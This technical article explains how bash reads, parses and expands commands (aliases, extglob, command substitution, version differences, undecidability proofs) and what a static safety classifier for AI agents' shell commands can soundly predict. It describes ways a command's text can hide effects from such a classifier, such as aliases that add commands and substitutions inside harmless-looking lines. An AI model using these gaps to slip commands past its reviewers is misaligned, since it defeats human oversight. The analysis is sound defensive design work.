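# Why bash cannot be fully parsed before it is run, and what a command safety classifier can still establish

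## What does bash do between reading a line and running a command?

Bash is a shell, a program that reads commands as text and starts other programs to carry them out. Brian Fox wrote it at the Free Software Foundation as a successor to Stephen Bourne's Unix shell of the 1970s, hence the name Bourne-Again SHell. Chet Ramey now maintains it. Bash runs on nearly every version of Unix, and it is also a programming language, with variables, loops, conditionals and functions. POSIX, a written standard whose current edition comes from The Open Group (2024), defines the core of that language, and bash adds its own extensions.

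AI agents that write software or maintain machines do much of their work by proposing shell commands, and something has to decide which of those commands may run. One option is a safety classifier, a program that reads a proposed command before it runs and returns allow, ask or deny. The classifier has only the command's text and whatever it can safely assume about the machine. This is sometimes enough, but because of the order in which bash does things, the text sometimes doesn't determine which program will start, and occasionally doesn't even determine where one command ends and the next begins.

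### The loop

GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the bash manual, divides the handling of a command into seven steps:

1. Read input from a file, from a string or from the terminal.
2. Break the input into tokens, which are either words or operators such as `|` and `>`.
3. Parse the tokens into commands.
4. Expand the words, replacing variables and patterns by their results.
5. Perform redirections, such as sending output to a file.
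6. Execute the command.
7. Optionally wait for it to finish, and collect its exit status, a number in which zero means success.

The third step produces a parse tree, a structure that shows which parts of the text are commands, arguments, operators and redirections. Building one takes more than a list of special words, because a word's role depends on its position. In *The Bourne-Again Shell*, Ramey gives the line `for for in for; do for=for; done; echo $for`, which is valid and prints `for`. In that line, `for` opens a loop, names a variable and serves as plain data.

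Bash goes through these steps for one piece of a script at a time, which is the most important fact for a classifier. The Open Group requires a shell that is reading a program to execute each complete command, usually a line, before it tokenizes and parses the next. Ramey (2014) explained on a mailing list that the shell reads at least one complete line, parses it into commands, and only then executes any of them. GNU's *Aliases* adds that when a loop or conditional spans several lines, bash reads all of those lines before executing any of them.

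A three-line script makes the point. The word `fi` closes a conditional, and here it has nothing to close:

```
echo one
echo two
fi
```

If a script has `echo one`, `echo two` and `fi` on separate lines, bash prints `one` and `two` before it parses `fi` and reports a syntax error. If the same commands are on one line, as `echo one; echo two; fi`, bash prints neither word, because it has to parse the whole line before running any of it.

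Python, by contrast, parses the whole file before running the first statement. Given a file with two print statements and a stray bracket at the bottom, it reports the error and prints nothing. Oil Shell's *New Terminology*, a post from a project to build a new shell, calls such languages statically parsed, meaning that the parse tree and any parse errors are available before the program starts. Java and JavaScript are also statically parsed. A checker for one of these languages can start from a complete parse tree of the file, while a checker for bash has to start from text that bash will parse only after the earlier lines have run and taken effect.

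The piecemeal reading goes further than one might expect. Ramey explains that POSIX obliges the shell to consume only the input it needs for the current command and to leave the rest for the programs it runs. Suppose, then, that bash receives this script through a pipe:

```
read x
hello
echo "$x"
```

The first line runs `read`, which takes the next line of the input, `hello`, and stores it in `x`. Although `hello` looks like a command, it never reaches the parser, and the script prints `hello`. If you save the same three lines in a file and run the file by name, `read` takes its input from the keyboard instead, and bash then tries to run a program called `hello`.

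### Simple commands and the words in them

The basic unit in the parse tree is the simple command, which consists of optional variable assignments, a command word with its arguments, and redirections. Loops, pipelines and conditionals combine simple commands. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) presents a mathematical model of the shell's behaviour that also runs as a working shell. Greenberg and Blatt found simple commands to be the most complicated part of command evaluation. A simple command "may not even run a command", because it may only set a variable or create an empty file.

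Much of the complication comes from word expansion, in which bash replaces variables, substitutions and patterns with their results just before a command runs, as the standard specifies. The parser leaves `$x` in the tree as the two characters `$x`, and bash looks up the value only when it is about to run the command. In `cd docs; ls *`, the `*` therefore expands to the files in `docs`, although bash parsed it while still in the parent directory.

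POSIX puts expansion in four stages, always in this order:

1. **Substitution.** Working from the beginning of the word to its end, the shell replaces a leading `~` by a home directory, `$x` by the value of the variable, `$(date)` by the output of the command inside the brackets, and `$((2+3))` by `5`.
2. **Field splitting.** Results of the first stage that stood outside double quotes break into separate words, by default at spaces, tabs and newlines. A variable called `IFS` holds the list of separators.
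3. **Pathname expansion.** A pattern such as `*.txt` becomes the list of existing files that match it. If none match, the pattern stays as it is. An option, `set -f`, turns this stage off.
4. **Quote removal.** The quotation marks and backslashes of the original word disappear, having done their work.

Bash puts one stage of its own in front, according to GNU's *Shell Expansions*: brace expansion, which turns `{a,b}.txt` into `a.txt b.txt`.

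The order of expansion has consequences that surprise people who use the shell every day. Greenberg and Blatt set a variable `usr` to `root` and print `~$usr`. The output is `~root` instead of a home directory, because the shell checks for a login name after the tilde before it expands `$usr`, and the literal text `$usr` is not a login name. In another of their examples, a directory holds files named `a`, `b` and `c`, and the variable `x` holds `a b`. `ls $x` lists two files because the shell splits the value into two arguments, while `ls "$x"` receives a single argument and reports that there is no file called `a b`.

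Expansion can run programs and change variables as well as rewrite text. To expand `$(date)`, the shell opens a pipe, starts a copy of itself to run `date`, reads the output and waits for the copy to finish. So `echo "$(date)"` starts a program while bash is still preparing the arguments of `echo`. A classifier that allows a line because its command word is `echo` would miss any command inside `$(...)`. The expansion `${x:=5}` sets `x` to 5 if `x` is unset or empty.

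There is good news for the classifier in the order, though. Expansion comes after parsing, and its results do not go back to the parser. Take these two lines:

```
x='one; date'
echo $x
```

The output is `one; date`. No second command runs, because bash built the tree before it expanded the variable, and so treated the semicolon as an ordinary character. A variable can change the text of a word, the number of words, and even which program runs, but its value cannot add an operator to the command that contains it.

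### One command from start to finish

Suppose the variable `dir` holds `my notes`, the name of a folder, and the next line is:

```
ls -l "$dir" > listing.txt
```

Bash reads the line and splits it into five tokens: `ls`, `-l`, `"$dir"`, `>` and `listing.txt`. The third token still has its quotation marks and dollar sign because the tokenizer doesn't substitute anything. The parser then builds one simple command, with `ls` as the command word, two arguments, and a redirection of output to `listing.txt`.

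Bash sets the redirection aside and expands the remaining words from left to right. `ls` and `-l` contain nothing to expand. In `"$dir"`, Bash first replaces the variable with its value, `my notes`. Field splitting does not split the value at the space, because the variable is in double quotes. Pathname expansion also leaves the value unchanged, and would do so even if the folder's name contained a star, because the star would be quoted too. Quote removal then deletes the two quotation marks, leaving a list of three items: `ls`, `-l` and `my notes`.

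Bash then sets up the redirection by opening `listing.txt` for writing, which creates the file if it does not exist and empties it if it does. (If the `noclobber` option is on, bash refuses to overwrite an existing file, and the command fails here.) This happens before `ls` starts, so if the folder does not exist, `ls` prints an error and `listing.txt` is left empty.

Bash determines what `ls` refers to only at this point. Because the name contains no slash, bash first looks for a function or built-in command with that name. If it finds neither, it searches the directories listed in the variable `PATH`. Usually it finds the standard `ls` program, starts it as a separate process with the three-item list, waits for it to finish, and records its exit status. Bash then reads the next line.

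Without the quotation marks, `ls` would have received `my` and `notes` as two arguments. If `dir` had been unset, the quoted version would have passed `ls` an empty argument, and `ls` would have failed. The unquoted version would have passed no argument, and `ls` would have listed the current directory. If `dir` had held `-R`, `ls` would have treated it as an option even with the quotation marks, because double quotes around a plain variable guarantee only that it expands to one word, not how the program interprets that word.

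### What the shell carries from one command to the next

The trace depended on the value of `dir`, the setting of `noclobber`, the contents of `PATH` and the current directory, none of which appear in the line. They are all part of the shell state, which is everything the running shell stores that affects later commands. Greenberg and Blatt's model takes three lines of symbols to list this state, which includes variables, functions, aliases, options and the working directory, as well as the exit status of the last command, background jobs, and traps, which are commands the shell will run when it receives a given signal.

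Not every command can alter this state. A program that bash starts as a separate process gets a copy of part of it and, according to the GNU manual's section on the execution environment, cannot affect the original. The same is true of a subshell, a copy of the shell process that bash creates for commands in parentheses. For example, `cd docs` changes the shell's current directory, but `(cd docs)` leaves it unchanged. Separate processes can still change files, which later commands may read.

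The same text can do different things at different times when an agent runs it. If the agent's tool keeps one bash process open between commands, an assignment that the classifier approved ten commands ago may change what the current command does. If the tool starts a fresh shell each time, less state carries over from earlier commands, but the starting environment and the files on disk can still affect what the command does.

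### What a classifier has to predict

To judge a command, a safety classifier needs to know its effects: which programs it starts, with which arguments, and which files it writes, whether through a redirection or through a program. A stricter policy may also depend on which files it reads, which network connections it makes and how it changes the shell state. Working this out from the text without running the command is called static analysis. It requires knowledge of the shell, to turn the text into argument lists, and knowledge of each program, such as the fact that `touch` creates files, to determine the effects of running it with those arguments.

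The property that makes such an analysis trustworthy is soundness. Let *c* be the command, and let *S* be the set of states that the classifier's assumptions permit, where a state covers both the shell state and the files the command will find on disk. Write *E(c, s)* for the set of effects that *c* actually has when bash runs it from state *s*, and *P(c)* for the set of effects the analysis predicts. The analysis is sound for *c* if

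> for every *s* in *S*: *E(c, s)* ⊆ *P(c)*

In words: whatever permitted state the command starts from, everything it does is on the predicted list. The list may contain more. Consider:

```
test -f notes.txt && touch found.txt
```

The command checks whether `notes.txt` exists and, if so, creates `found.txt` or updates its timestamp. Without looking at the disk, nobody can tell whether the second half will run, so a sound analysis predicts that the command may write `found.txt`. On a machine without `notes.txt`, the write doesn't happen, but the analysis is still sound. An analysis that predicted no writes would be wrong on any machine where `notes.txt` exists.

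Predicting too few effects is a worse error than predicting too many. Suppose the policy permits a set of effects *A*, and the classifier allows a command only when its predicted effects *P(c)* lie inside *A*. If the analysis is sound, the actual effects *E(c, s)* lie inside *P(c)* and therefore inside *A*, so an allowed command does nothing the policy forbids. When the analysis predicts too many effects, *P(c)* may extend outside *A* even though the command is harmless, and a person is then asked to review it unnecessarily. When it predicts too few, some actual effects lie outside *P(c)*, so an allow verdict no longer guarantees that the command complies with the policy.

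Soundness alone is easy to achieve. An analysis that predicts "this command may do anything" for every input is sound, but a classifier built on it would never allow a command. The hard part is keeping *P(c)* small enough to be useful while still covering every case.

Much of that work goes into the set *S*. For example, if the classifier may assume that `n` holds a single digit, ten file names cover every case of `touch "report-$n.txt"`. If `n` may hold any text, it may contain slashes that put the file in another directory, so the prediction has to cover many more files. Because the prediction for the same command depends on these assumptions, a claim of soundness means little until someone has written them down.

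One assumption is which shell will run the command. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 places relevant to the shell where the edition of POSIX they used leaves behaviour "unspecified" and 17 where it leaves it "undefined". Shells differ in those places, so an analysis that is sound for one shell may be unsound for another. A claim of soundness therefore has to be about bash, and strictly about a particular version with particular options.

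### Two kinds of unknown

A classifier can lack two quite different things.

A classifier may lack the parse tree, because bash parses each line in the state left by earlier lines, and part of that state can change the text before the tree exists. The standard example is an alias, a name that bash replaces with other text while it is still reading. If `show` is an alias for `date; cat`, then `show notes.txt` is two commands. Otherwise it is one. Ramey remarks that aliases can even change the shell's grammar.

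In other cases, the classifier may have the right tree but lack information needed to tell what will run. The tree for `$viewer notes.txt` is certain to be one simple command with two words and no operators, but it doesn't identify the program. The same problem arises when a command's name may belong to a function, and with `eval "$x"`, where the tree contains a command with one argument and bash later parses the contents of that argument as new code.

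People who disagree about whether bash "can be parsed" are often talking about different items on this list. The Oil Shell post says that shell is statically parseable except for one extension added in bash 4.0 in 2009. Aliases aside, this is a useful correction to the shell's reputation for having an unparseable grammar. But parsing `$viewer` is easy and doesn't show which command it will run.

The two gaps also call for different handling. When the tree is certain, the classifier can identify the missing piece and report that only the first word is unknown. It can stay sound by letting *P(c)* cover every value the word might take, or by declining to approve the command. When the tree is uncertain, there may be no single unknown to identify, because bash can divide even entirely literal text into different commands from the ones the classifier examined. Widening the prediction for one word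 does not fix that. The classifier needs some reason from outside the line to believe that nothing in the shell's state will change the parse.

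## How can one command change the way later lines are parsed?

Bash's parser uses a table of aliases and a few options as it reads each line, and ordinary commands can change both. A command can therefore change how bash parses the next line, even if that line contains no variables. Aliases are the most powerful of these mechanisms because an alias can replace a word with almost any text.

### Alias substitution

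The `alias` command stores a name and a value. When bash later finds that name as an unquoted word where a simple command could begin, it reads the value in its place. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024) requires the shell to resume tokenizing at the start of the value. A semicolon in an alias's value therefore ends a command, whereas one in a variable's value is an ordinary character.

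Here are two harmless aliases:

```
alias show='date; cat'
alias unless='if !'
```

The alias `show` from the earlier example turns `show notes.txt` into two commands. The alias `unless` inserts reserved words, such as `if` and `while`, that belong to the shell's grammar. The line `unless test -f notes.txt; then touch notes.txt; fi` is a valid conditional while the alias is active, but without the alias bash reports a syntax error at `then`.

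An alias's value doesn't have to be a complete piece of shell code. *Bash-Compliant PaSh* (Sabar, 2024), an undergraduate thesis at Brown University, gives an alias whose value ends with an opening quotation mark, so a line that uses it needs only the closing one. In *Alias expansion is under-specified*, Pollock asked the POSIX working group to clarify the rules. In the discussion that followed, one contributor described a script that sets the alias `doit` either to nothing, so the rest of the line runs, or to `#`, so the rest of the line becomes a comment.

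The working group settled in 2019 on exact conditions. A word is open to alias substitution if:

- it contains no quoting characters;
- it is a valid alias name;
- an alias of that name is in effect;
- it did not itself come from expanding the same alias;
- it could be the command word of a simple command, judging only by the word itself and what came before it.

Because of the condition on quoting, `\ls` never triggers an alias called `ls`. The condition on repeated expansion keeps `alias ls='ls -F'` from looping forever. The standard doesn't specify whether an alias may replace a reserved word. GNU (2022) lists protection for reserved words among the changes bash makes in POSIX mode, a setting that brings it closer to the standard, so in its default mode an alias can replace `if`.

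Bash can also expand an alias in an argument. If an alias's value ends in a blank, bash checks the following word for an alias too. For example, if `show` is still defined and someone adds `alias nice='nice '` (`nice` runs a program at lower priority), then `nice show notes.txt` becomes `nice date; cat notes.txt`. A classifier that checked only the command word against the alias table would miss the extra command.

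Shells differ in the details of alias expansion. If an alias's value ends in `&` and the user types another `&` directly after the alias's name, some shells join the two characters into the operator `&&`. Bash keeps them separate by adding a space after the value. *Oil's Parser Doesn't Worry About Aliases and Prompts* (2020), from the Oils shell project, reports alias tests on which four shells did not agree in every case.

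### When a new alias takes effect

Bash expands aliases when it reads a command but changes the alias table when it executes `alias`. The three scripts below show the consequences. Each starts by turning on alias expansion, which is normally off in scripts, and assumes that the machine has no program called `hi`.

Here the definition and the use share a line:

```
shopt -s expand_aliases
alias hi='echo hello'; hi
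```

Bash reports that it cannot find a command called `hi`. It had already parsed both commands on the line before it ran `alias`. Moving the use to a line of its own fixes this:

```
shopt -s expand_aliases
alias hi='echo hello'
hi
```

This prints `hello`. Inside a function, separate lines are not enough:

```
shopt -s expand_aliases
greet() {
  alias hi='echo hello'
  hi
}
greet
greet
hi
```

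Both calls to `greet` fail to find `hi`, and then the last line prints `hello`. Bash parsed the function body once, when it read the definition, before the alias existed. The first call creates the alias, but the second call runs the same parse tree. Jarc (2008) explained to a user on the bash mailing list that both the alias and the option have to be in place before bash reads the function. Loops and conditionals that span several lines behave the same way.

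People have been running into this for decades. In 1990, Ramey told a newsgroup that bash and the Korn shell expand aliases when they read a command. Litmaath, in *POSIX alias expansion bugs (in bash 1.05)*, objected that this meant a semicolon and a newline were not always equivalent, and called it a design bug. Ramey (2024) answered a similar bug report by quoting the manual.

The rule that bash parses the whole line first applies only to the text of that line. Bash parses the argument of `eval` and the contents of a sourced file (one that the current shell reads and runs itself, with the command `.`) later, and in each case it works through one complete command at a time. An experiment in the discussion that Pollock opened makes use of this. A file called `dot` contains two lines, `alias foo="echo 2"` and `foo`. In an interactive shell, the user enters:

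```
alias foo="echo 1"
. ./dot; foo
foo
```

The output is `2`, then `1`, then `2`. Bash turned the `foo` on the middle line into `echo 1` before it opened the file. Inside the file, the new definition applied from the next line on, and it was still in effect when bash read the final `foo`. A classifier given the alias table as it stood when the user pressed Enter would predict the `1`, but it would have to read the file to predict the `2` before it.

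### Which shells expand aliases

An interactive shell, which takes commands from a person at a terminal, expands aliases by default. A shell running a script or a command string does not, unless the `expand_aliases` option is on. In POSIX mode, every shell expands aliases by default. Bash enters that mode when it starts with `--posix`, when it runs `set -o posix`, or when it starts under the name `sh`, as it does on systems where `sh` is a link to bash.

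According to The Open Group's *alias* (2024), an alias definition affects the current shell and its subshells but not the programs that the shell starts. A new bash process therefore begins with no aliases.

When an agent starts a fresh non-interactive shell for each command, the alias table is empty and alias expansion is off, so normally no alias can alter the first line. The environment can change this, because before a non-interactive bash runs its command, it runs any file named in `BASH_ENV` and turns on any options listed in `BASHOPTS`. A classifier that relies on the fresh shell must take into account what these variables contain and whether the tool starts bash in POSIX mode.

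The first line of a proposed multi-line command may also turn expansion on. The classifier can handle this more easily when that line is in the command itself than when the command sources it from a file.

If the tool keeps one session open, aliases accumulate. A session attached to a simulated terminal will usually count as interactive, so an alias that the agent defined an hour ago still rewrites what it types now. The classifier can list the shell's aliases with `alias -p`. In a second exchange with Ramey (2024), a user complained that `alias -p`, run inside a compound command, lists a new alias that doesn't yet work there. Ramey answered that the alias exists by the time `alias -p` runs. The list is accurate, but bash had already parsed the compound command using the earlier aliases. The classifier therefore needs the list from just before bash reads the proposed command, with nothing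 else running in between.

Loading the user's profile runs whatever commands the user has put there, which may define aliases. An interactive shell expands those aliases immediately, but a non-interactive shell doesn't expand them until something turns alias expansion on, which the profile itself may do.

Profiles also contain most aliases. Schröder and Cito (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization*, collected 2,204,199 alias definitions from shell files on GitHub, and 85.74 per cent came from common startup files. The most frequent alias name was `ls`, with 83,782 definitions, and `grep` came third. A classifier would probably allow both commands with little scrutiny.

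Most of the redefinitions are mild. The argument people most often added to `ls` was `--color=auto`, which colours the listing. Schröder and Cito classed 14.48 per cent of all aliases as overriding a command's defaults, 4.56 per cent as substituting one command for another, and 4.25 per cent as running a command with administrator rights. If an alias turns `apt` into `sudo apt` and the classifier sees only `apt`, it still counts the commands correctly but badly underestimates what they can do.

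Their counts also show that no more than 15 per cent of the definitions can contain two or more commands, if every definition contains at least one. The definitions contained 2,534,167 commands in all, about 330,000 more than the number of definitions. So most aliases in this collection change a program or its arguments without changing the number of commands. The collection comes from people who publish their configuration files, and over a fifth of the aliases came from files for zsh, a different shell. It is a reasonable guide to what a developer's profile may contain, but a poor guide to the contents of a container built for an agent.

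### Extended patterns, POSIX mode and other settings

Among the options that change parsing, Sabar singles out `extglob`, which adds extra forms of file-name pattern:

```
shopt -s extglob
ls !(*.txt)
```

The second line lists everything whose name does not end in `.txt`. With `extglob` off, the same line is a syntax error, because an opening parenthesis is normally an operator and cannot appear there. The timing is the same as for aliases, so if both commands are on one line, bash rejects the line before it runs `shopt`.

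A syntax error is a fairly safe outcome, since bash runs nothing on that line. But `extglob` can also change which of two valid parse trees bash builds. In a script with `extglob` off, `!(date)` runs `date` in a subshell and reverses its exit status, because `!` is the reserved word for negation. With `extglob` on, bash reads the whole string as a pattern for file names and doesn't run `date`. In an empty folder, it looks for a command named `!(date)` and fails.

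POSIX mode also changes parsing in ways other than turning on alias expansion. Normally `time` is a reserved word that times the pipeline after it, so bash parses `time -p ls` as the command `ls` with timing requested. In POSIX mode, bash doesn't treat `time` as reserved if the next word begins with a hyphen. It then parses `time -p ls` as a simple command that runs a separate program called `time` with the arguments `-p` and `ls`.

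Interactive shells add history expansion, in which `!!` stands for the previous command line. Bash replaces `!!` before tokenizing, so a classifier needs the previous command line to interpret it. The locale (language settings), which a command can change by assigning a variable, also affects parsing in rare cases. A contributor to the discussion under Pollock pointed out that `echo voilà123` is two words in a locale that uses UTF-8, the encoding most systems now use, but three in an older locale on the Solaris operating system, where one of the two bytes that encode `à` counts as a blank.

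Sabar lists three commands that change parsing: `alias`, `shopt -s extglob` and `unset`, which he describes as removing aliases. The inclusion of `unset` looks like a slip, since according to GNU, `unalias` removes aliases, while `unset` removes variables and functions.

### The inside of `$(...)` in different versions

The text inside `$(...)` is a small program, and bash has to find its closing parenthesis before it can finish the word around it. *Bash-5.2 Release available* (Ramey, 2022) describes a rewrite in which bash calls its full parser on the inner text during the first reading. Before version 5.2, which came out on 26 September 2022, bash used separate, improvised code to find the end of the substitution and left proper parsing until the substitution was about to run.

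Ramey notes that the new method catches syntax errors much earlier, and this can affect whether other commands run. For example, in `echo one; echo $(fi)`, the `fi` again has nothing to close. Older versions of bash print `one` and report the error only when they reach the substitution. From 5.2 on, the error makes the whole line invalid, so bash prints only an error message.

While Ramey was working on the change in 2021, a tester typed the same nested substitution, spread over several lines, into three versions of bash. Version 5.0 accepted it. Version 5.1 and the development version each printed an error message partway through, but kept reading and ran the command correctly.

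In POSIX mode, according to GNU, bash expands aliases inside a command substitution when it first parses the substitution. In default mode, it generally waits until the substitution runs, so an alias can work there even on the line that defines it. With alias expansion on, `alias hi='echo hello'; echo "$(hi)"` prints `hello` in default mode, although a plain `hi` in the same place would fail. A classifier that assumed an alias never works on the line that defines it would wrongly predict that the substitution fails.

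Bash 5.3 added another form of command substitution, which runs a command in the current shell. `echo "${ date; }"` runs `date` in 5.3, but earlier versions report a bad substitution. Linux Magazine's *New in Bash 5.3* warns that users of enterprise Linux distributions may have to wait for 5.3, so old and new versions will be in use side by side, and a classifier needs the Bash version to predict what such a line will do.

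### Why parsing the whole script in advance misses these changes

With the option `-n`, bash reads the commands in a script and reports syntax errors without executing anything. This makes `bash -n` safe to use on an unknown script, but the result can be wrong because bash doesn't run the `shopt` and `alias` lines and so parses everything after them under the settings it started with.

`bash -n` reports a syntax error in the two-line `extglob` script, even though the script works. It reports nothing for a script that turns on alias expansion, defines the alias `show` and then uses it, because `show notes.txt` is also valid as a single command when the alias isn't expanded. A clean result means only that the text has a valid parse under the starting settings. The output doesn't include the parse tree, so readers can't tell from it which parse `bash -n` found.

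Sabar encountered the same limit while building libbash, a Python library that calls bash's own parser and returns the syntax tree. Sabar built it as part of a project to extend PaSh, which speeds up shell scripts by running parts of them in parallel. Using bash's parser avoids most of the mistakes a reimplementation would make, but libbash parses the entire script before any of it runs, so it misses the same changes as `bash -n`.

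Sabar tested libbash on 473 scripts from bash's own test suite. He parsed each one, printed the tree as a script, parsed that script and compared the two trees. The test passed for 433 scripts, and he traced all but one of the failures to bugs in bash's printing code. This is good evidence that libbash copies the parser's output faithfully. But both parses ran without executing anything, so the trees would match even where a running bash would have built a different one. The test also treats any script that bash's parser rejects as invalid, so it would not report a failure if a working `extglob` script didn't parse. When Sabar later ran scripts through PaSh and compared the results, he excluded those that change parsing.

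One possible repair is to execute only the lines that affect parsing and skip the rest. Sabar considered this and gave an example of where it breaks down. With the alias from earlier, it looks like this:

```
shopt -s expand_aliases
if some_complex_command; then
  alias show='date; cat'
fi
show notes.txt
```

Whether the last line contains one command or two depends on whether `some_complex_command` succeeds, and in general the only way to find out is to run it. The formal argument that parsing bash is undecidable uses the same construction. Sabar concluded that a completely correct bash parser has to execute scripts, and he made libbash ignore commands that change how later lines are parsed. For future work, he suggested executing them only at the top level of a script, outside any conditional or function, because in his experience people usually put them there.

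## Is parsing bash undecidable, and what does that rule out?

A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every program. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in 1936. The developers of two shell parsers have argued that parsing shell scripts before running them is also undecidable. One argument uses aliases and the other uses arrays, and they define parsing differently.

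### A loop or a syntax error

The alias argument comes from CoLiS, a French research project on the scripts that Debian, a Linux distribution, runs with administrator rights when it installs or removes a package. The project wanted to prove such scripts correct, and for that it first needed a parser. Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2018), in *Parsing [S]hell*, show why this is hard with a short script:

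```
if ./foo; then
  alias mystery="for"
else
  alias mystery=""
fi
mystery i in a b; do echo $i; done
```

(A bash script would also have to turn on alias expansion.) Bash runs the whole conditional before it reads the last line, so the alias is already in effect. If `./foo` succeeds, the last line becomes `for i in a b; do echo $i; done`, a loop that prints `a` and `b`. If `./foo` fails, `mystery` expands to nothing and the line starts with `i in a b;`, a simple command that would run a program called `i`. The shell then reports a syntax error because the `do` that follows isn't part of a loop.

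An earlier version of this argument appears in *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017). Its example puts an alias in front of a complete `for` loop. The alias has either the value `ls` or no value, so the word `for` is either an argument of `ls` or the start of a loop. The paper argues that nobody can classify the words of such a script without executing it, and that the task is therefore undecidable.

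That last step needs more argument, because many questions that require execution are decidable. If `./foo` contains only `test 2 -gt 1`, an analyser can work out that it succeeds and parse the last line correctly. But `./foo` may be any program, and showing that this makes parsing undecidable takes a proof.

### From the halting problem to a parse tree

The usual method is a reduction, which shows that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to have no solution. Let `M` be any program that only computes and prints, with its input built in. Put it into this script:

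```
shopt -s expand_aliases
./M > /dev/null
alias mystery="for"
mystery i in a b; do echo $i; done
```

If `M` halts, whether it succeeds or fails, bash goes on to the third line, defines the alias, and parses the last line as a loop. If `M` never halts, bash waits on the second line forever and never reads the last one. So bash parses the last line as a loop if and only if `M` halts. A procedure that could tell, for every script, whether bash ever parses the last line as a loop would solve the halting problem, so none exists.

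When `M` runs forever, the last line has no parse tree, so the answer to whether bash *ever* parses it as a loop is no. Running the script can confirm a yes, since the loop eventually appears, but it can't confirm a no, because however long we wait, `M` might still finish. If `M` searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and stops when it finds one, predicting the parse means settling the conjecture.

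This reduction does not rule out a parser that only has to return the right tree for every line bash reaches. The line in this script is a loop whenever bash reaches it, so a parser could ignore `M`, always return a loop, and never disagree with bash. The script with `./foo` shows that even this weaker requirement is impossible to meet in general, because there bash can reach the last line with either value of the alias.

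Suppose there were a checker, Q, that always finishes. Given the script and the text of `foo`, it returns "loop" or "error", and its answer is right whenever bash reaches the last line. Now write `foo` as follows:

1. Read its own text from disk.
2. Run Q on the script together with that text.
3. Succeed if Q returned "error", and fail if Q returned "loop".

Because Q always finishes, `foo` finishes too, and bash reaches the last line. If Q returned "error", `foo` succeeded, the alias stands for `for`, and the line is a loop. If Q returned "loop", `foo` failed, the alias is empty, and the line is a syntax error. Q is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

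Both proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states, so in principle one could detect that a program had entered the same state twice and would run forever. But a machine with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, which is far too many for this to help on any ordinary computer.

### An array subscript with two parse trees

Andy Chu, who develops OSH, the bash-compatible shell of the Oils project, used a different construct in *Parsing Bash is Undecidable* (2016). Bash has two kinds of array. An indexed array numbers its elements, while an associative array labels them with strings. Chu's script chooses between them at run time:

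```
if test $# -eq 0; then
  declare -a array
else
  declare -A array
fi
b=1
array[X=b+2*3]=c
```

The first line tests whether the user ran the script without arguments. If so, `array` is indexed, and otherwise it is associative. A few more lines print the index that the script has used, the value stored there, and the variable `X`:

| Printed | No argument (indexed) | One argument (associative) |
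|---|---|---|
| Index | `7` | `X=b+2*3` |
| Value | `c` | `c` |
| `X` | `7` | `undefined` |

For an indexed array, bash treats the text in the square brackets as arithmetic. Variables need no dollar sign there, so `b+2*3` is 1 + 6, or 7. The equals sign assigns 7 to `X`, and bash stores `c` in element 7. The parse tree, slightly simplified, is:

```
assign
  target: element of array
    index: assign
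      variable X
      add
        variable b
        multiply 2, 3
  value: string "c"
```

For an associative array, the same characters are a plain string. Bash uses them as the label and never sets `X`:

```
assign
  target: element of array
    key: string "X=b+2*3"
  value: string "c"
```

Chu turns this script into an argument for undecidability by replacing the test on the first line with arbitrary code. The array's type then depends on that code's result, which no parser can predict in general. The argument about Q applies here too, with the two array types replacing the two alias values.

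### Two definitions of parsing

Chu called the array subscript "the only construct in bash that's impossible to parse up front". The CoLiS researchers, who wrote the Morbig parser, gave aliases as the reason parsing is undecidable. They disagree mostly because they count different things as parsing.

*How to Parse Shell Like a Programming Language* (Chu, 2019) defines static parsing as recognising every part of a program "without reference to runtime data". This includes the structure inside arithmetic and `${...}`, which bash doesn't parse until it runs the command, so the definition requires more than bash's own parsing step does. It requires less for aliases, because Oils treats alias expansion as separate from parsing. OSH first parses the text as written, and later expands aliases by calling the parser again on the new text.

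Morbig follows the POSIX standard, in which alias expansion comes before syntactic analysis, so an undecidable expansion makes the parse undecidable. The subscript problem can't arise in POSIX shell, which has no associative arrays. In 2018 Morbig didn't yet analyse arithmetic expressions.

Both proofs are sound, and they don't contradict each other, but Chu's word "only" is hard to defend. Bash expands aliases while it reads a script, so its own parser produces both the loop and the syntax error in the `mystery` script. Bash also has at least one other construct of this kind, because a script can turn on `extglob` inside a conditional, and that option changes how bash parses a later `!(date)`. Chu's 2019 summary, that almost all of bash can be parsed statically, is easier to defend.

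The alias is a bigger problem for a safety classifier than Chu's line. If the parse tree shows only commands, arguments, operators and redirections, Chu's line has the same tree for both types of array, a simple command containing a single assignment. The uncertainty is confined to one word, and an analysis can cover it by predicting that `X` may change. With the alias, an analyser can't determine where the commands are or whether the line is valid.

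### Rice's theorem and the deleted file

A classifier also has to predict what a script will do, which is undecidable in general even when the parse tree is certain. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property depends only on how a program behaves, not on its text, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

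Whether a script ever deletes a given file is a property of this kind. Rice's theorem, in its usual form, is about the results that programs compute, while deleting a file is a side effect, but a direct reduction gives the same conclusion. Take `M` again, and assume that `scratch.txt` exists and that the user may delete it:

```
./M > /dev/null
rm scratch.txt
```

This script deletes the file if and only if `M` halts. It contains no aliases or arrays, and its parse tree is two simple commands. The same two steps in Python would be just as unpredictable, even though Python parses the whole file before running anything. Rice's theorem applies to programming languages in general, so replacing bash with a language that is easier to parse wouldn't avoid the problem.

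A program can easily check whether a script contains the word `rm`, which is a syntactic property, but the result doesn't determine whether the script deletes files. The `rm` may be on a line that never runs, and a script without `rm` may start another program that deletes files.

The theorem rules out an exact analysis, one that always finishes and whose predicted effects *P(c)* match the real effects for every script. Sound analysis is still possible. For example, an analyser can predict "may delete `scratch.txt`" for the script above without any information about `M`. But if a policy forbids deleting the file, a classifier that always finishes and never allows a script that deletes it must also withhold approval from some scripts that don't, because otherwise it would decide an undecidable question.

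Treinen drew the same conclusion for Debian in *Towards the Formal Verification of Maintainer Scripts*. He argued that any non-trivial notion of correctness is undecidable, and so "We will have to simplify and approximate."

### Undecidable questions and missing facts

Some of the published examples, as written, don't involve undecidability. Chu's script tests whether the user supplied an argument, which anyone can tell from the full command line.

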